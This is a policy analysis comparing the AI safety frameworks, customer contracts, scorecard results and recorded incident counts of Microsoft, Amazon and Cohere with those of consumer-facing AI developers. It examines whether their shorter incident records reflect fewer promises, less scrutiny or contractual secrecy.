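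Cohere's Aidan Gomez objected to the whole arrangement in an essay that Cohere published the next day. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but argued that a few Silicon Valley companies should not write the rules, or set the pace of progress, for everyone else. He called the group a cartel and compared it with the credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the SEC gave three agencies official status without publishing criteria that would let others qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the risky mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

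Gomez has a point that large developers could agree on tests only they can afford and call the result safety, though Cohere, as a smaller rival, also has a commercial reason to make this argument. But his objection to rules written by other companies does not explain why Cohere's own framework has no thresholds, since Cohere could set those itself. His example of the rating agencies also counts against any developer that makes the final safety decision itself. Part of his complaint is that the agencies took money from the companies whose securities they rated, which is an argument for independent evaluators.

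Cohere's other argument is that the risks of business AI differ from those of consumer AI. Cohere (2025), a short introduction to the framework, says the company does not focus on "speculative risks". That is fair for a tool that searches a bank's internal documents, but Gomez's essay describes banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries as some of the most high-stakes places to use AI, where a failure can disrupt essential services. He also writes that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving. If he is right, selling to businesses changes the kind of harm to expect but does not necessarily reduce it. The framework rates malware as unlikely because employers supervise their staff, and that rating looks a little out of date.

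On 17 September, an Amazon spokesperson said developers should release models only when they are safe and fully tested, but the company did not call for a slowdown, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). IT之家's *亚马逊：AI模型必须经过严格测试，确认足够安全才能发布* (2026) reports that the spokesperson also warned of risks if the industry did not do this collectively, and expected it to work with governments on suitable protections. In November, AWS head Matt Garman said AI safety cannot rely on an "emergency brake" and urged companies to deploy AI boldly, according to Moore's *Get the foundation right* (2026).

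Amazon's September statement is consistent with its framework, which also relies on testing before release. But Amazon named no test, threshold or deadline in the statement, so critics had nothing new to check. The episode also shows that the three companies have little in common on policy. Microsoft's leadership supported a slowdown, Amazon declined to, and Cohere attacked the companies that proposed it.

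### Which promises an outsider can check

To show that a company broke a promise, an outsider must know when the promise applies, what it requires and what the company did. For many of the promises in these frameworks, an outsider lacks at least one of these facts.

| Promise | What would establish a breach | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: publish information about the safety evaluation when launching a frontier model | Launch documents without that information | Yes |
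| Amazon: do not release a model above a threshold without appropriate safeguards | Full test results and an agreed meaning of "appropriate" | Rarely |
| Amazon: revisit the framework at least once a year | Internal records, if the text stays the same | No |
| Microsoft: publish each frontier model's risk rating | Model documents without a rating | Mostly |
| Microsoft: publish material revisions within 30 days of adopting them | The date on which Microsoft adopted them | Partly |
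| Microsoft: pause development if it cannot reduce a risk enough | Internal risk ratings and training records | No |
| Cohere: publish scores on standard tests such as BOLD for new model versions | Model documents without the scores | Yes |
| Cohere: do not launch a model with significant regressions | All results for the old and new models, and a definition of "significant" | Rarely |

Promises to publish something are the easiest to check, because anyone can see when the document is missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's tests and limitations. xAI might dispute that this was a breach, because it released Grok 4 in July 2025 and the final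 version of its framework in August.

Amazon has made the same kind of promise, and it committed to publishing when it launches a model. If it launched a frontier model and published nothing about the safety tests, a reporter could confirm in an afternoon that it had broken the promise. This bears on the explanation that these companies have made fewer promises, because Amazon has exposed itself to the sort of criticism that xAI received.

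Promises about safeguards are much harder to check, because words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" leave the company to judge its own work. The standard can also change as rivals release stronger models. Amazon's weapons and cyber thresholds count only the help that a model gives beyond what public tools already offer, and Microsoft takes existing open-weights models into account when it rates a risk, so the same model may later seem less dangerous. OpenAI avoided this problem in its "high" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which, according to METR, compares the model with the tools available in 2021. An outsider would still need test results to show that OpenAI had broken its rule.

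Only people inside Microsoft could easily tell whether it failed to pause development when it should have. Employees were an important source in the corporate fraud cases, and they would probably be the best source here too. Microsoft lets its staff report concerns anonymously through internal channels and promises to protect them from retaliation, but a lapse reported this way could be corrected without entering the public record.

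How often a company can break its promises depends on how many models it launches as well as how many promises it makes. A promise to publish evaluations applies to each new frontier model, so a developer that releases five in a year has five times as many chances to break it as a developer that releases one, even if their frameworks are identical.

### How the frameworks compare with those of consumer-facing developers

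For the organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of the documents. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (for example, with safeguards and security) and governance. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if the company did not mention the subject, to 100%. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider", so the scores partly reflect how easily outsiders could hold a company to its text.

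| Developer | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
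| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

All the scores are low, partly because the researchers compared a young industry with much older ones. A company that copied the best answer to each criterion from the other frameworks would score only 54%.

Amazon and Microsoft both scored at the median, two points below Google DeepMind and two points above xAI. OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI averaged 22.5%, but largely because of OpenAI's score. The other three averaged 19%, almost the same as Amazon and Microsoft. Microsoft also had the third-highest score of all twelve companies for treating risks.

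Cohere came last overall. Its framework is less detailed than any consumer-facing developer's, although it did better than xAI's on treating risks. METR found a similar pattern when it checked the same twelve companies' frameworks for nine common elements. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all nine, Amazon had eight, xAI six and Cohere four. Cohere's framework lacked thresholds for dangerous abilities, conditions for halting a release or development, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, and a timetable for evaluations.

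SaferAI's scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a short document can score lower than a careless one with a long document. The researchers also gave credit for having a process without judging whether it was any good, so a company could earn points for a threshold that was far too high. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%, and the researchers disclosed this as a possible conflict of interest.

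The assessment also ended before Microsoft and Anthropic revised their policies in February 2026. Microsoft might score slightly better now, because its new policy describes open-ended red-teaming to look for previously unknown types of risk, an area where almost every company scored zero. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks by July 2026, but it concludes that the frameworks "have weak teeth".

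This evidence supports the explanation that Cohere has few recorded lapses because it promises less. Cohere cannot break a threshold it never set, and most of its firmer statements concern ordinary security and documentation, which attract little press attention. It could release a model that gave serious help to someone building a radiological weapon and still remain within its bright line, as long as its own tests showed no significant regression.

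The explanation is much weaker for Amazon and Microsoft, because xAI and Google DeepMind also have vague frameworks but don't have short records. OpenAI is the only large consumer-facing developer whose framework is clearly more demanding, so a difference in promises might explain part of the gap in recorded lapses between OpenAI and the two cloud companies.

The SaferAI study deliberately covered only the frameworks, but developers of popular chatbots also make public statements about children's safety, privacy and how their assistants should behave. Amazon and Microsoft may have made fewer such promises about the AI they sell to businesses, or put them in contracts instead. A fair count of checkable promises would therefore have to include public statements about every product as well as the frameworks.

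## What the companies promise their customers

Developers also make promises in the contracts they sign with customers. Large customers negotiate theirs in private, but Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere publish the standard terms that other businesses accept. Outsiders can use these terms to partly check whether enterprise-focused developers put their safety assurances in contracts instead of public documents.

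Microsoft's *For Online Services* contains the general rules for its cloud products, including Copilot, and Azure has additional terms. AWS customers accept a Customer Agreement (AWS, 2026), last updated in June, and a much longer set of Service Terms (AWS, 2026), which cover Bedrock and the Nova models. Businesses that use the models Cohere hosts accept its *Commercial SaaS Agreement* (2025). SaaS, or software as a service, runs on the supplier's machines. Cohere's private installations are a separate product, and Sacra believes they bring in most of its revenue, so the published agreement probably governs only a small part of its business.

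### What a business customer gets

| | Microsoft | AWS | Cohere (hosted service) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of customer data | Will not train foundation models on it unless the customer instructs it to | Will not train Bedrock or Nova models on prompts or answers | May use it to improve its products and share it with third parties |
| Copyright claims over output | Defends the customer, under several conditions | Defends the customer if the output came from Nova or another listed service | Covers the customer, with exceptions such as late payment |
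| Downtime | Separate guarantees for many services | Credit for charges made while a service was down | No credits |
| Limit on what the developer pays for other failures | Depends on the customer's licensing agreement | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months |
| Changes to the terms | Existing terms last until the subscription ends, except for new features | At any time, by posting a new version | At any time, by giving or posting notice |

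Microsoft and AWS handle data much as a cautious buyer would want. Cohere's hosted terms are surprisingly loose for a company that sells privacy. Cohere may pass a customer's prompts to outside companies, which may use them for their own purposes, and it warns customers that they submit data at their own risk. Customers also need a separate agreement to send any personal information other than their staff's business contact details. A bank that negotiates its own contract presumably gets much better terms.

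Microsoft and AWS both add a data-processing addendum, which covers security and personal data. European law requires a company that handles personal data for another business to report a breach to that business without undue delay, and to allow audits. Cloud suppliers usually answer audit requests with certificates and reports from outside auditors, commonly a certificate for ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, or a SOC 2 report on whether a company's security controls work. Customers normally have to keep SOC 2 reports confidential. Cohere's standard agreement gives customers no right to an audit and no promise that Cohere will tell them about a breach, though they must tell Cohere about unauthorised use.

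These audits are useful, but they cover a narrow kind of safety. An auditor might check who can access a customer's files and how quickly staff respond to a break-in. A developer could pass such an audit even if its model would help someone make nerve gas.

The strongest promises concern copyright. If someone sues a customer claiming that a Nova model's output copied protected work, AWS defends the case and pays any judgment or settlement. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes this protection as uncapped. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), compiled by an automated tracker, reports that AWS extended the protection to its DevOps and security agents in August 2026.

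Microsoft attaches more conditions to its copyright commitment. Customers lose the protection if they disable the content filters or other safety systems in the product that produced the output. This gives businesses a financial reason to leave the filters on, which may also protect people outside the contract. According to SAMexpert (2026), a licensing consultancy, customers of products with adjustable safety systems have had to follow Microsoft's published safeguards since August 2026, even if they never change the default settings. SAMexpert also reports that in June Microsoft removed the commitment's label from Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents, without announcing it.

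### Who pays for severe harm

Copyright, downtime and data security matter to the customer but have little to do with severe harm to other people. On that subject, the companies mostly impose duties on the customer.

Microsoft warns that it did not design its online services for any use in which a failure could kill or seriously injure someone, or damage property or the environment. It calls this "High-Risk Use" and allows it only at the customer's own risk. If someone sues Microsoft over such a use, the customer must pay any damages and Microsoft's legal costs, without limit, even if the claim is that Microsoft designed the service negligently.

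AWS says its AI services are not intended for hazardous environments or critical systems, and it makes the customer responsible for any liability from such use. Customers must also cover AWS's losses from almost any third-party claim over their use of its services, and the 12-month limit on liability does not apply to this duty. For customers in the European Union, AWS makes an exception for losses caused by its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Cohere accepts no liability to the customer for personal injury or death, even in cases of gross negligence, as far as the law allows.

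An injured person who never signed the contract can still sue the developer under ordinary law, but the contract determines who ultimately pays. Making the customer pay makes some sense, because a hospital is better placed than Microsoft to decide whether a doctor should check a model's answer. But the hospital cannot retrain the model or test it before release, and the developer has less financial reason to do those things well if someone else covers the losses.

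The companies also set rules on misuse. Microsoft forbids customers to distribute malware or break into other systems, and Cohere's *Usage Policy* forbids much the same. AWS may suspend a customer whose activity poses a security risk to a third party. Microsoft has tightened its controls during 2026, according to its *Summary of Changes* (2026). In April, it added guardrails for high-risk content to the list of features that need its approval. In May, it added terms on automated classifiers, which are programs that look for forbidden uses. In June, it extended its code of conduct to other developers' models on its platform.

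These rules could prevent serious harm, but they mostly give the company powers rather than duties. Microsoft "may" run classifiers and AWS "may" suspend a dangerous customer, but neither would break a promise to its customers if it didn't. None of the three companies promises in its main agreement to test a model for dangerous abilities, keep it below a threshold or withdraw it if safeguards fail.

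Facial recognition is an exception. AWS has suspended police use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. Other law enforcement agencies that use it for investigations must publish a description of how they use facial recognition. AWS also requires a trained person to examine the evidence before anyone acts on a match that could affect someone's civil liberties. Microsoft bars American police departments from its facial recognition services. Both companies can therefore write contracts that protect people who are not their customers. They adopted these limits after years of public criticism of police facial recognition, so outside pressure probably contributed.

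### How a failure travels under the contract

Suppose an American chain of garden shops uses a Nova model on Bedrock to run an assistant for its shoppers. The assistant wrongly tells a shopper that two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the fumes put her in hospital.

The shopper or the chain will probably be the first to notice. Amazon says Bedrock does not store or review customers' prompts and answers. AWS runs automated checks for abuse, but they may find nothing suspicious because the shopper asked an honest question.

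The chain may tell AWS about a dangerous answer, but the Customer Agreement does not require it to. Nor does the agreement require AWS to warn other customers whose assistants might make the same mistake. Cohere requires customers to report unauthorised use, and Microsoft's cloud agreement, in a copy kept by the reseller Summit 7, requires them to report security incidents and possible misuse of their accounts. Neither requirement covers a bad answer given to an authorised user. Disclosure laws may add other duties.

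AWS also forbids customers to issue a press release or make "any other public communication" about their use of its services without its permission, though the chain can apologise without naming its supplier. If AWS privately explains what went wrong, the chain will probably have to keep the explanation confidential until five years after the contract ends. The shopper can speak freely, but she may not know that Amazon built the model.

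The chain is unlikely to be compensated. AWS provides its services "as is", without a warranty, and it owes no credit for downtime because the assistant was working when it gave the answer. If the chain has a valid claim and has been paying $5,000 a month for Bedrock, it can recover at most $60,000. AWS also excludes indirect losses, such as lost profits.

If the shopper sues both companies, the chain has to cover AWS's losses. In return, the chain can control AWS's defence and settle the case for money. A settlement that requires AWS to do something else, such as change the model, needs AWS's written consent, so the easiest way to end the case leaves the model unchanged.

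A dispute between the chain and AWS would go to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge and there is normally no public court file. The chain could not join other customers in a group claim. In eight other countries, including Australia, Brazil and India, AWS requires both sides to keep even the existence of an arbitration secret. Customers in the European Union go to court in Luxembourg.

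Cohere, the least famous of the three companies, sends disputes to the courts in Toronto, so a lawsuit against it would be more likely to leave a public record. But its confidentiality clause covers nearly everything a customer learns through the contract and has no end date. A customer may disclose this information when the law requires it, but not simply to warn the public. Cohere, however, may publicly name a customer without asking.

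Responsibility would also be harder to assign if the chain had chosen another developer's model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists separate terms from the companies that sell those models. Microsoft takes no responsibility for models it classes as "Non-Microsoft Products", which include many in the Azure catalogue.

In this example, the failure becomes public mainly if the shopper talks to a reporter or files a lawsuit. The terms don't stop her, but they restrict what the people who know most about the failure can say. As a result, a smaller share of such failures is probably detected, which supports the explanation that these developers have few recorded lapses because they receive less scrutiny.

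### Who may publish test results

Outside tests could reveal dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt. The three companies differ a lot in how much testing they allow.

AWS lets customers test its services and publish the results if they include enough information for others to repeat the test. In return, AWS may test the customer's products and publish what it finds. The customer's permission to publish is in the Service Terms, which take priority over the Customer Agreement, so the agreement's ban on public communication should not prevent a customer from publishing a benchmark. But customers who try a beta version of an unreleased product must keep their observations, and even the product's existence, confidential.

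Microsoft's general terms do not ban benchmarking. A competitor that publishes a comparison must, if asked, explain how to repeat it and give Microsoft access to the competitor's product for testing. The condition is reasonable and should not be a problem for a university.

Cohere's agreement bars customers from benchmarking its hosted service or using it to monitor "availability, performance or functionality." It also bars uses that harm Cohere's reputation, which could cover almost any test with an embarrassing result. The agreement makes no exception for safety researchers, although Cohere could give them permission separately.

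Under this ban, a customer who repeated a test on the hosted service to check the scores that Cohere promises to publish would break the agreement. The ban is also hard to reconcile with Cohere's commitment to the White House to reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities. Researchers can avoid the clause if Cohere releases a model's weights under a separate licence.

Permission to benchmark may not cover the most useful safety tests. Red-teamers often need to evade the restrictions in "metaprompts", the hidden instructions that control how a model behaves, but Microsoft forbids customers to do this. A tester might also ask a model to create malware, but Cohere prohibits using its services for that purpose. Developers need such rules against real attackers, but without a clear exception for safety testing, honest researchers risk losing access too.

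### What the developer cannot see

Business customers often pay for privacy, and the more they get, the less a developer can learn about how its models behave. When a customer uses a model that Microsoft sells through Foundry, Azure's platform for AI models, Microsoft normally stores the prompts and answers temporarily to look for abuse. If its automated systems flag something, authorised employees may read it.

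Customers can apply for an exemption called "Modified Abuse Monitoring". Microsoft has to approve each customer and may later ask it to confirm that it still meets the conditions. Microsoft therefore knows who the customer is, but under these terms it no longer has stored conversations to examine when something goes wrong.

Amazon keeps less by default. It says that Bedrock does not store or review prompts, and that Amazon continuously monitors its models after release through automated detection and content filters. Both can be true because a program can scan text as it passes through and then discard it. But if researchers discover a new method of attack in March, Amazon cannot search January's conversations for earlier cases. Its employees also cannot read a flagged conversation to decide whether the program was right.

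Some customers use AI tools entirely offline. Microsoft sells some of its AI tools in containers, which are software packages that customers can run on their own machines without an internet connection. It offers a similar arrangement for Azure Local, which runs Azure on the customer's hardware. Microsoft keeps the right to audit how many processor cores an Azure Local customer uses. This protects its income, but Microsoft can't learn what a model wrote from a count of cores.

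The difference is greatest at Cohere. On its hosted service, Cohere may monitor how customers use its models and may demand access to a customer's application to check that it follows the rules. When customers run the same models in a private installation, Cohere says it sees none of their data. Its safety framework relies on employers to prevent misuse, and in a private installation only the employer monitors use.

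A bank that installs Cohere's model privately may keep detailed logs and employ people to read them, and it may notice a fault sooner than Cohere would have. But each bank sees only its own cases. Ten banks might each find one odd answer and dismiss it, while a developer that could see all ten would recognise a pattern. Any count of incidents that Cohere published would also leave out those its customers never reported.

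### Whether contracts can replace public commitments

A defender of these companies might argue that they promise less in public because they promise more to customers, who are better able to hold them to it. A large bank can hire its own testers, demand evidence before it signs and switch to another supplier. AWS and Cohere both let customers end the standard contract without proving that the company did anything wrong. Losing a major customer may worry a developer more than a critical article. Because many customers share the same model, a safeguard that one bank insists on could also protect the others.

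When Microsoft launched the MAI-Thinking-1 model in June 2026, it told business buyers that the model's training data was "clean and appropriately licensed". Its technical paper described a crawl of about 1.2 trillion web pages, filtered to roughly 794 billion, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft's first reasoning model arrives with a provenance pitch* (2026). The trade publication advised buyers to get the licensing claim written into their contracts, along with a right to audit the training-data records and compensation if the claim proved false. These terms would give a customer much stronger assurance than Microsoft's statement alone.

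But that customer would be protecting itself from a copyright lawsuit, and it has much less reason to pay to protect strangers from harm. If a model helps a terrorist in another country make a weapon, a bank that uses the same model to summarise loan applications loses almost nothing. Some customers may themselves be the danger, and they won't ask for stronger safeguards.

Few customers could test for severe risks even if they wanted to. Nemesys Insights helped Amazon assess Nova Premier's weapons risk, and METR helped assess whether the model could automate AI research. A company with Amazon's resources wanted outside specialists for this work, so an ordinary insurer or retailer is unlikely to manage it alone.

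The standard contracts do not make the public promises enforceable either. AWS states that its agreement replaces any earlier statements to the customer on the same subject. The policies that form part of the agreement include AWS's acceptable-use and privacy rules but not Amazon's frontier safety framework. Cohere has a similar clause. A customer who chose Nova because of Amazon's framework would therefore struggle to sue for breach of contract if Amazon ignored it. An outsider would have even less chance, because the AWS agreement gives almost no rights to people who did not sign it.

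Even if contracts did contain strong safety promises, they might not explain the difference in recorded lapses, because OpenAI and Google also sell to businesses under contract. Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere would have to give customers better safety assurances than OpenAI and Google do, and nothing in their standard terms suggests that they do. Contracts do seem to replace public promises on data handling, copyright and reliability, but not on severe harm.

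Negotiated contracts could still change this conclusion, but there is little evidence about them. ComplexDiscovery reports that buyers now routinely ask about training-data licences and protection from copyright claims, but it gives no survey figures and does not mention weapons or cyberattacks. There appears to be no public survey of how many business customers ask for evidence on severe risks, and no court case in which a customer sued one of these companies for breaking a promise about a model's safety. The lack of cases means little for AWS, because most American disputes would go to arbitration.

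Government contracts can partly show what AI developers promise their customers. The British government's procurement site, for example, has a contract notice with a Microsoft customer agreement attached. A researcher could collect such documents from several countries and search them for promises about dangerous abilities, independent tests and incident reports. Governments have more reason than most buyers to worry about weapons and attacks on infrastructure, so if their contracts lack such promises, contracts with private buyers such as banks probably rarely include them.

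## Scorecards, incident counts and press coverage

Contracts keep many failures private, so public comparisons of developers depend on what journalists, researchers and volunteers have collected. Those collections only partly support the idea that enterprise-focused developers have few recorded lapses. Amazon and Microsoft are among the companies with the most recorded AI incidents, while Cohere is not near the top of any of the main counts.

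### Incident counts by developer

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of cases in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. Not every incident is a safety lapse. If a fraudster uses a voice tool to clone a grandson's voice, the tool's developer may not have broken any commitment. Incident counts are therefore a rough substitute for counts of recorded lapses. There appears to be no complete public list of broken commitments that covers both groups of developers.

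*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest count. It combined the AI Incident Database with two similar collections and found 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The researchers could match 1,901 of these to companies that file reports with the SEC. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Tesla, Amazon (with 150 incidents) and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the matched incidents, and 140 other companies accounted for the rest.

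OpenAI was not in the matched sample because it did not file with the SEC, but it had more incidents than any SEC filer except Alphabet. Among the other private companies, TikTok, Anthropic and X had the most. Amazon and Microsoft therefore have fewer recorded incidents than OpenAI and Google, but more than almost every other company.

Even the gap with OpenAI is fairly new. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) gives an older count from the AI Incident Database, which lists Amazon as the deployer in 21 incidents and OpenAI in 20. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies entries from the same database, shows a steep rise in OpenAI's incidents in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Before then, OpenAI had mainly sold access to its models through an API, much as Cohere does now, and it too had few recorded incidents. The rise shows how quickly a developer's record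 can grow once the public can use its product directly, although it can't be attributed to the public chatbot alone, because OpenAI's models also became more capable and far more people used them.

Many of the incidents recorded under Amazon's and Microsoft's names have little to do with selling AI models to businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft* page includes Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages on Twitter in 2016, Bing's chatbot, and a photo mix-up on the news site MSN. Its entries for Amazon include a pricing algorithm and AI-written books in the Kindle store. Allmendinger and colleagues also refer to Amazon systems that injured workers. Exceptions include an algorithm that Microsoft built for a city government in Argentina to predict teenage pregnancies.

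The premise is more plausible for the AI that these companies sell to organisations than for the companies as a whole. However, nobody has published a count by product, and the database makes one hard to assemble. Amazon's cloud division has two pages of its own, *AWS* and *Amazon Web Services (AWS)*, so a reader who looks up only "Amazon" may miss cases involving its cloud tools. Microsoft's incidents are spread across entries for Bing, MSN.com and Windows Paint.

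Allmendinger and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning brands and subsidiaries to their parent companies. This gives a fairer total for each company, but it combines incidents from very different products. For example, a collision involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, adds to Amazon's total even though it doesn't help a bank assess Bedrock.

### How an incident enters the record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The people who run the database then have to pick up the report and decide that it fits their definition of an incident.

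Small disadvantages at each filter compound. If 80% of a public chatbot's failures pass each filter, about 26% of them end up in the database. If 50% of a private business system's failures pass each one, fewer than 2% do. These percentages are invented, but at such rates the public chatbot would have about 17 times as many recorded incidents even if both systems failed equally often.

Mengesha and colleagues think an incident is most likely to be recorded if it is sudden, dramatic, clearly caused by AI and harmful to an English-speaking consumer who complains. A chatbot's shocking answer that spreads on social media fits this description well. They think the least likely to be recorded are slow, diffuse harms that organisations have reasons to keep quiet about. Their example is a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that gives lower scores to people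 from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue the case, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone identifying the pattern. Many of the uses that Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft sell to banks and governments resemble the credit model more than the chatbot.

Raw incident counts depend on how widely people use a system, as well as how often it causes harm per use and how often people report that harm. OpenAI could have a much longer record than Cohere simply because ChatGPT has far more users. Researchers would need usage figures to correct for this, but developers rarely publish them for business products.

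A small group of people also decides what goes into the AI Incident Database. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, the database held 1,460 incidents drawn from 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions. Most contributors had passed on articles they had read and had not searched systematically for incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka point out in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the press, nearly all of them from English-language reports.

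Daniel Atherton, who edits the database, warns against reading much into clusters. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 entries added between May and July 2026. A large group came from Kosovo because Atherton noticed some manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. If an editor searched as persistently for failures at Cohere, its count might rise without any change in the company's conduct.

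Of the 122 titles in that batch, from Incident 1471 to Incident 1592, eleven mention ChatGPT, OpenAI or GPT-4o. Five mention xAI's Grok, three mention Google's Gemini, one mentions Claude and one mentions Copilot. None mentions Cohere, Bedrock or Nova. The batch includes a deliberate sweep of older chatbot cases, so these counts are a better guide to which names dominate the record than to the size of their lead.

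The batch includes several business failures, mostly from the legal profession. Lawyers filed documents containing invented quotations or cases, and judges or opponents noticed. One entry concerns CoCounsel, a legal research tool from Westlaw. Lawyers are business customers just as banks are, but courts publish and check lawyers' filings, while most work inside a bank is not public. This suggests that a business failure can enter the record fairly easily when the customer's work is public.

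The CoCounsel title names the tool but not the model underneath it, which is often what enterprise-focused developers supply. Allmendinger and colleagues' main count includes only the companies that provided or deployed the finished system. When they also counted suppliers of components, such as a general-purpose model inside another company's product, they added just 53 incidents, seven of them through Amazon. The number is more likely to be low because reports rarely identify these models than because the models rarely contribute to harm. A reporter can see the product's name but usually has to ask which model it runs on.

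Databases also contain many incidents with no known developer, almost half of the total according to MIT. Many of these are scams, so it would be wrong to assume that they are mainly hidden failures at Cohere or AWS. Allmendinger and colleagues found no named company in 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents involving malicious use. Atherton told TIME that when a scam circulates on Facebook, reports implicate Meta but do not identify the tool that the scammers used. The company that the public recognises gets the blame, as happened with the clothing brands that campaigners targeted.

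### What companies report about themselves

Developers could correct some of this bias by reporting their own failures, but they seldom do. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to SEC filings and found that the companies had reported 33 of them, or 1.7%, in those filings.

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and had expected companies to contribute to it. McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that they hold back mainly because of liability. An injured person has to establish a harm to win damages, and a company's honest internal account of what went wrong may help to do so if a court orders the company to hand it over. Many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which contain similar information without describing anything as a harm.

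This incentive affects OpenAI as much as Amazon, so it cannot by itself explain a difference between them. It matters more when nobody else is likely to report the failure, as in a private installation at a bank.

A company that looks for misuse and publishes what it finds can also make its own record longer. In November 2025, for instance, Anthropic published a report on a cyber-espionage campaign that it had disrupted. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an incident index from OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, lists the companies' investment in detection as a source of bias.

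AI companies reward outsiders for finding different kinds of failure from those the press reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compared AI companies' vulnerability policies with 319 incidents from 2011 to 2024. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft paid a lot of attention to model theft and to inputs designed to fool a model, but these made up less than 10% of the incidents, while toxic content and false information made up 47%. Business customers probably care a lot about theft and manipulated inputs, but few recorded incidents involve either. The comparison can't show whether such attacks are rare, well defended against or poorly reported.

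None of these sources has a reliable direct measure of press attention. The AI Incident Database shows how many news reports accompany each entry, but that number depends partly on the people who submit them. Richards and colleagues found that one prolific contributor often submits most of the reports for an incident, and one such contributor described stopping when new articles added nothing or time ran out. The database has 28 reports for the chatbot Tay and one for an accidental exposure of 38 terabytes of internal data by Microsoft's researchers, but these counts don't show that Tay received 28 times as much press attention.

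A better measure would be the number of articles about each company's AI in a news archive, divided by the number of people using that AI. The count would have to separate articles about safety from those about share prices, and articles about Bedrock from those about Amazon's online shop. Until someone does this, the claim that journalists pay less attention to enterprise AI rests on indirect evidence, though there is a fair amount of it.

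### What the White House study measured

Wang and colleagues avoided the bias of news coverage by scoring the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments using only documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point whenever they found enough public evidence that it had met an indicator. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, and the whole team discussed the rest.

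The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Microsoft scored 73%, Amazon 67% and Cohere 43%.

| Commitment (points available) | Microsoft | Amazon | Cohere | IBM | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Sharing information on risks (4) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Protecting model weights (3) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
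| Rewarding outside reports of flaws (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images (4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Public reporting (7) | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Research on risks to society (4) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Work on large social problems (3) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total (30) | 22 | 20 | 13 | 16 | 25 | 24 |

A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point. The company may have broken its promise or kept it without saying so. Cohere scored zero for protecting its model weights, but so did ten other companies, and a company has good reasons not to publish details of its security. OpenAI's zero for reporting its model's limitations and Anthropic's zero for advancing privacy are not good evidence that either company did nothing in those areas.

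A point can also be weak evidence of good practice. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. Companies that make no audio or image generators could earn all four points for marking AI-generated content without doing anything. Cohere sells mostly text models, so it probably earned almost a third of its 13 points this way. If that commitment were excluded from the scoring, Cohere's score would fall to 35%.

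Some of the results are now out of date. Amazon received no point for red-teaming by outsiders, but it has since published an evaluation of Nova Premier that outside specialists helped carry out.

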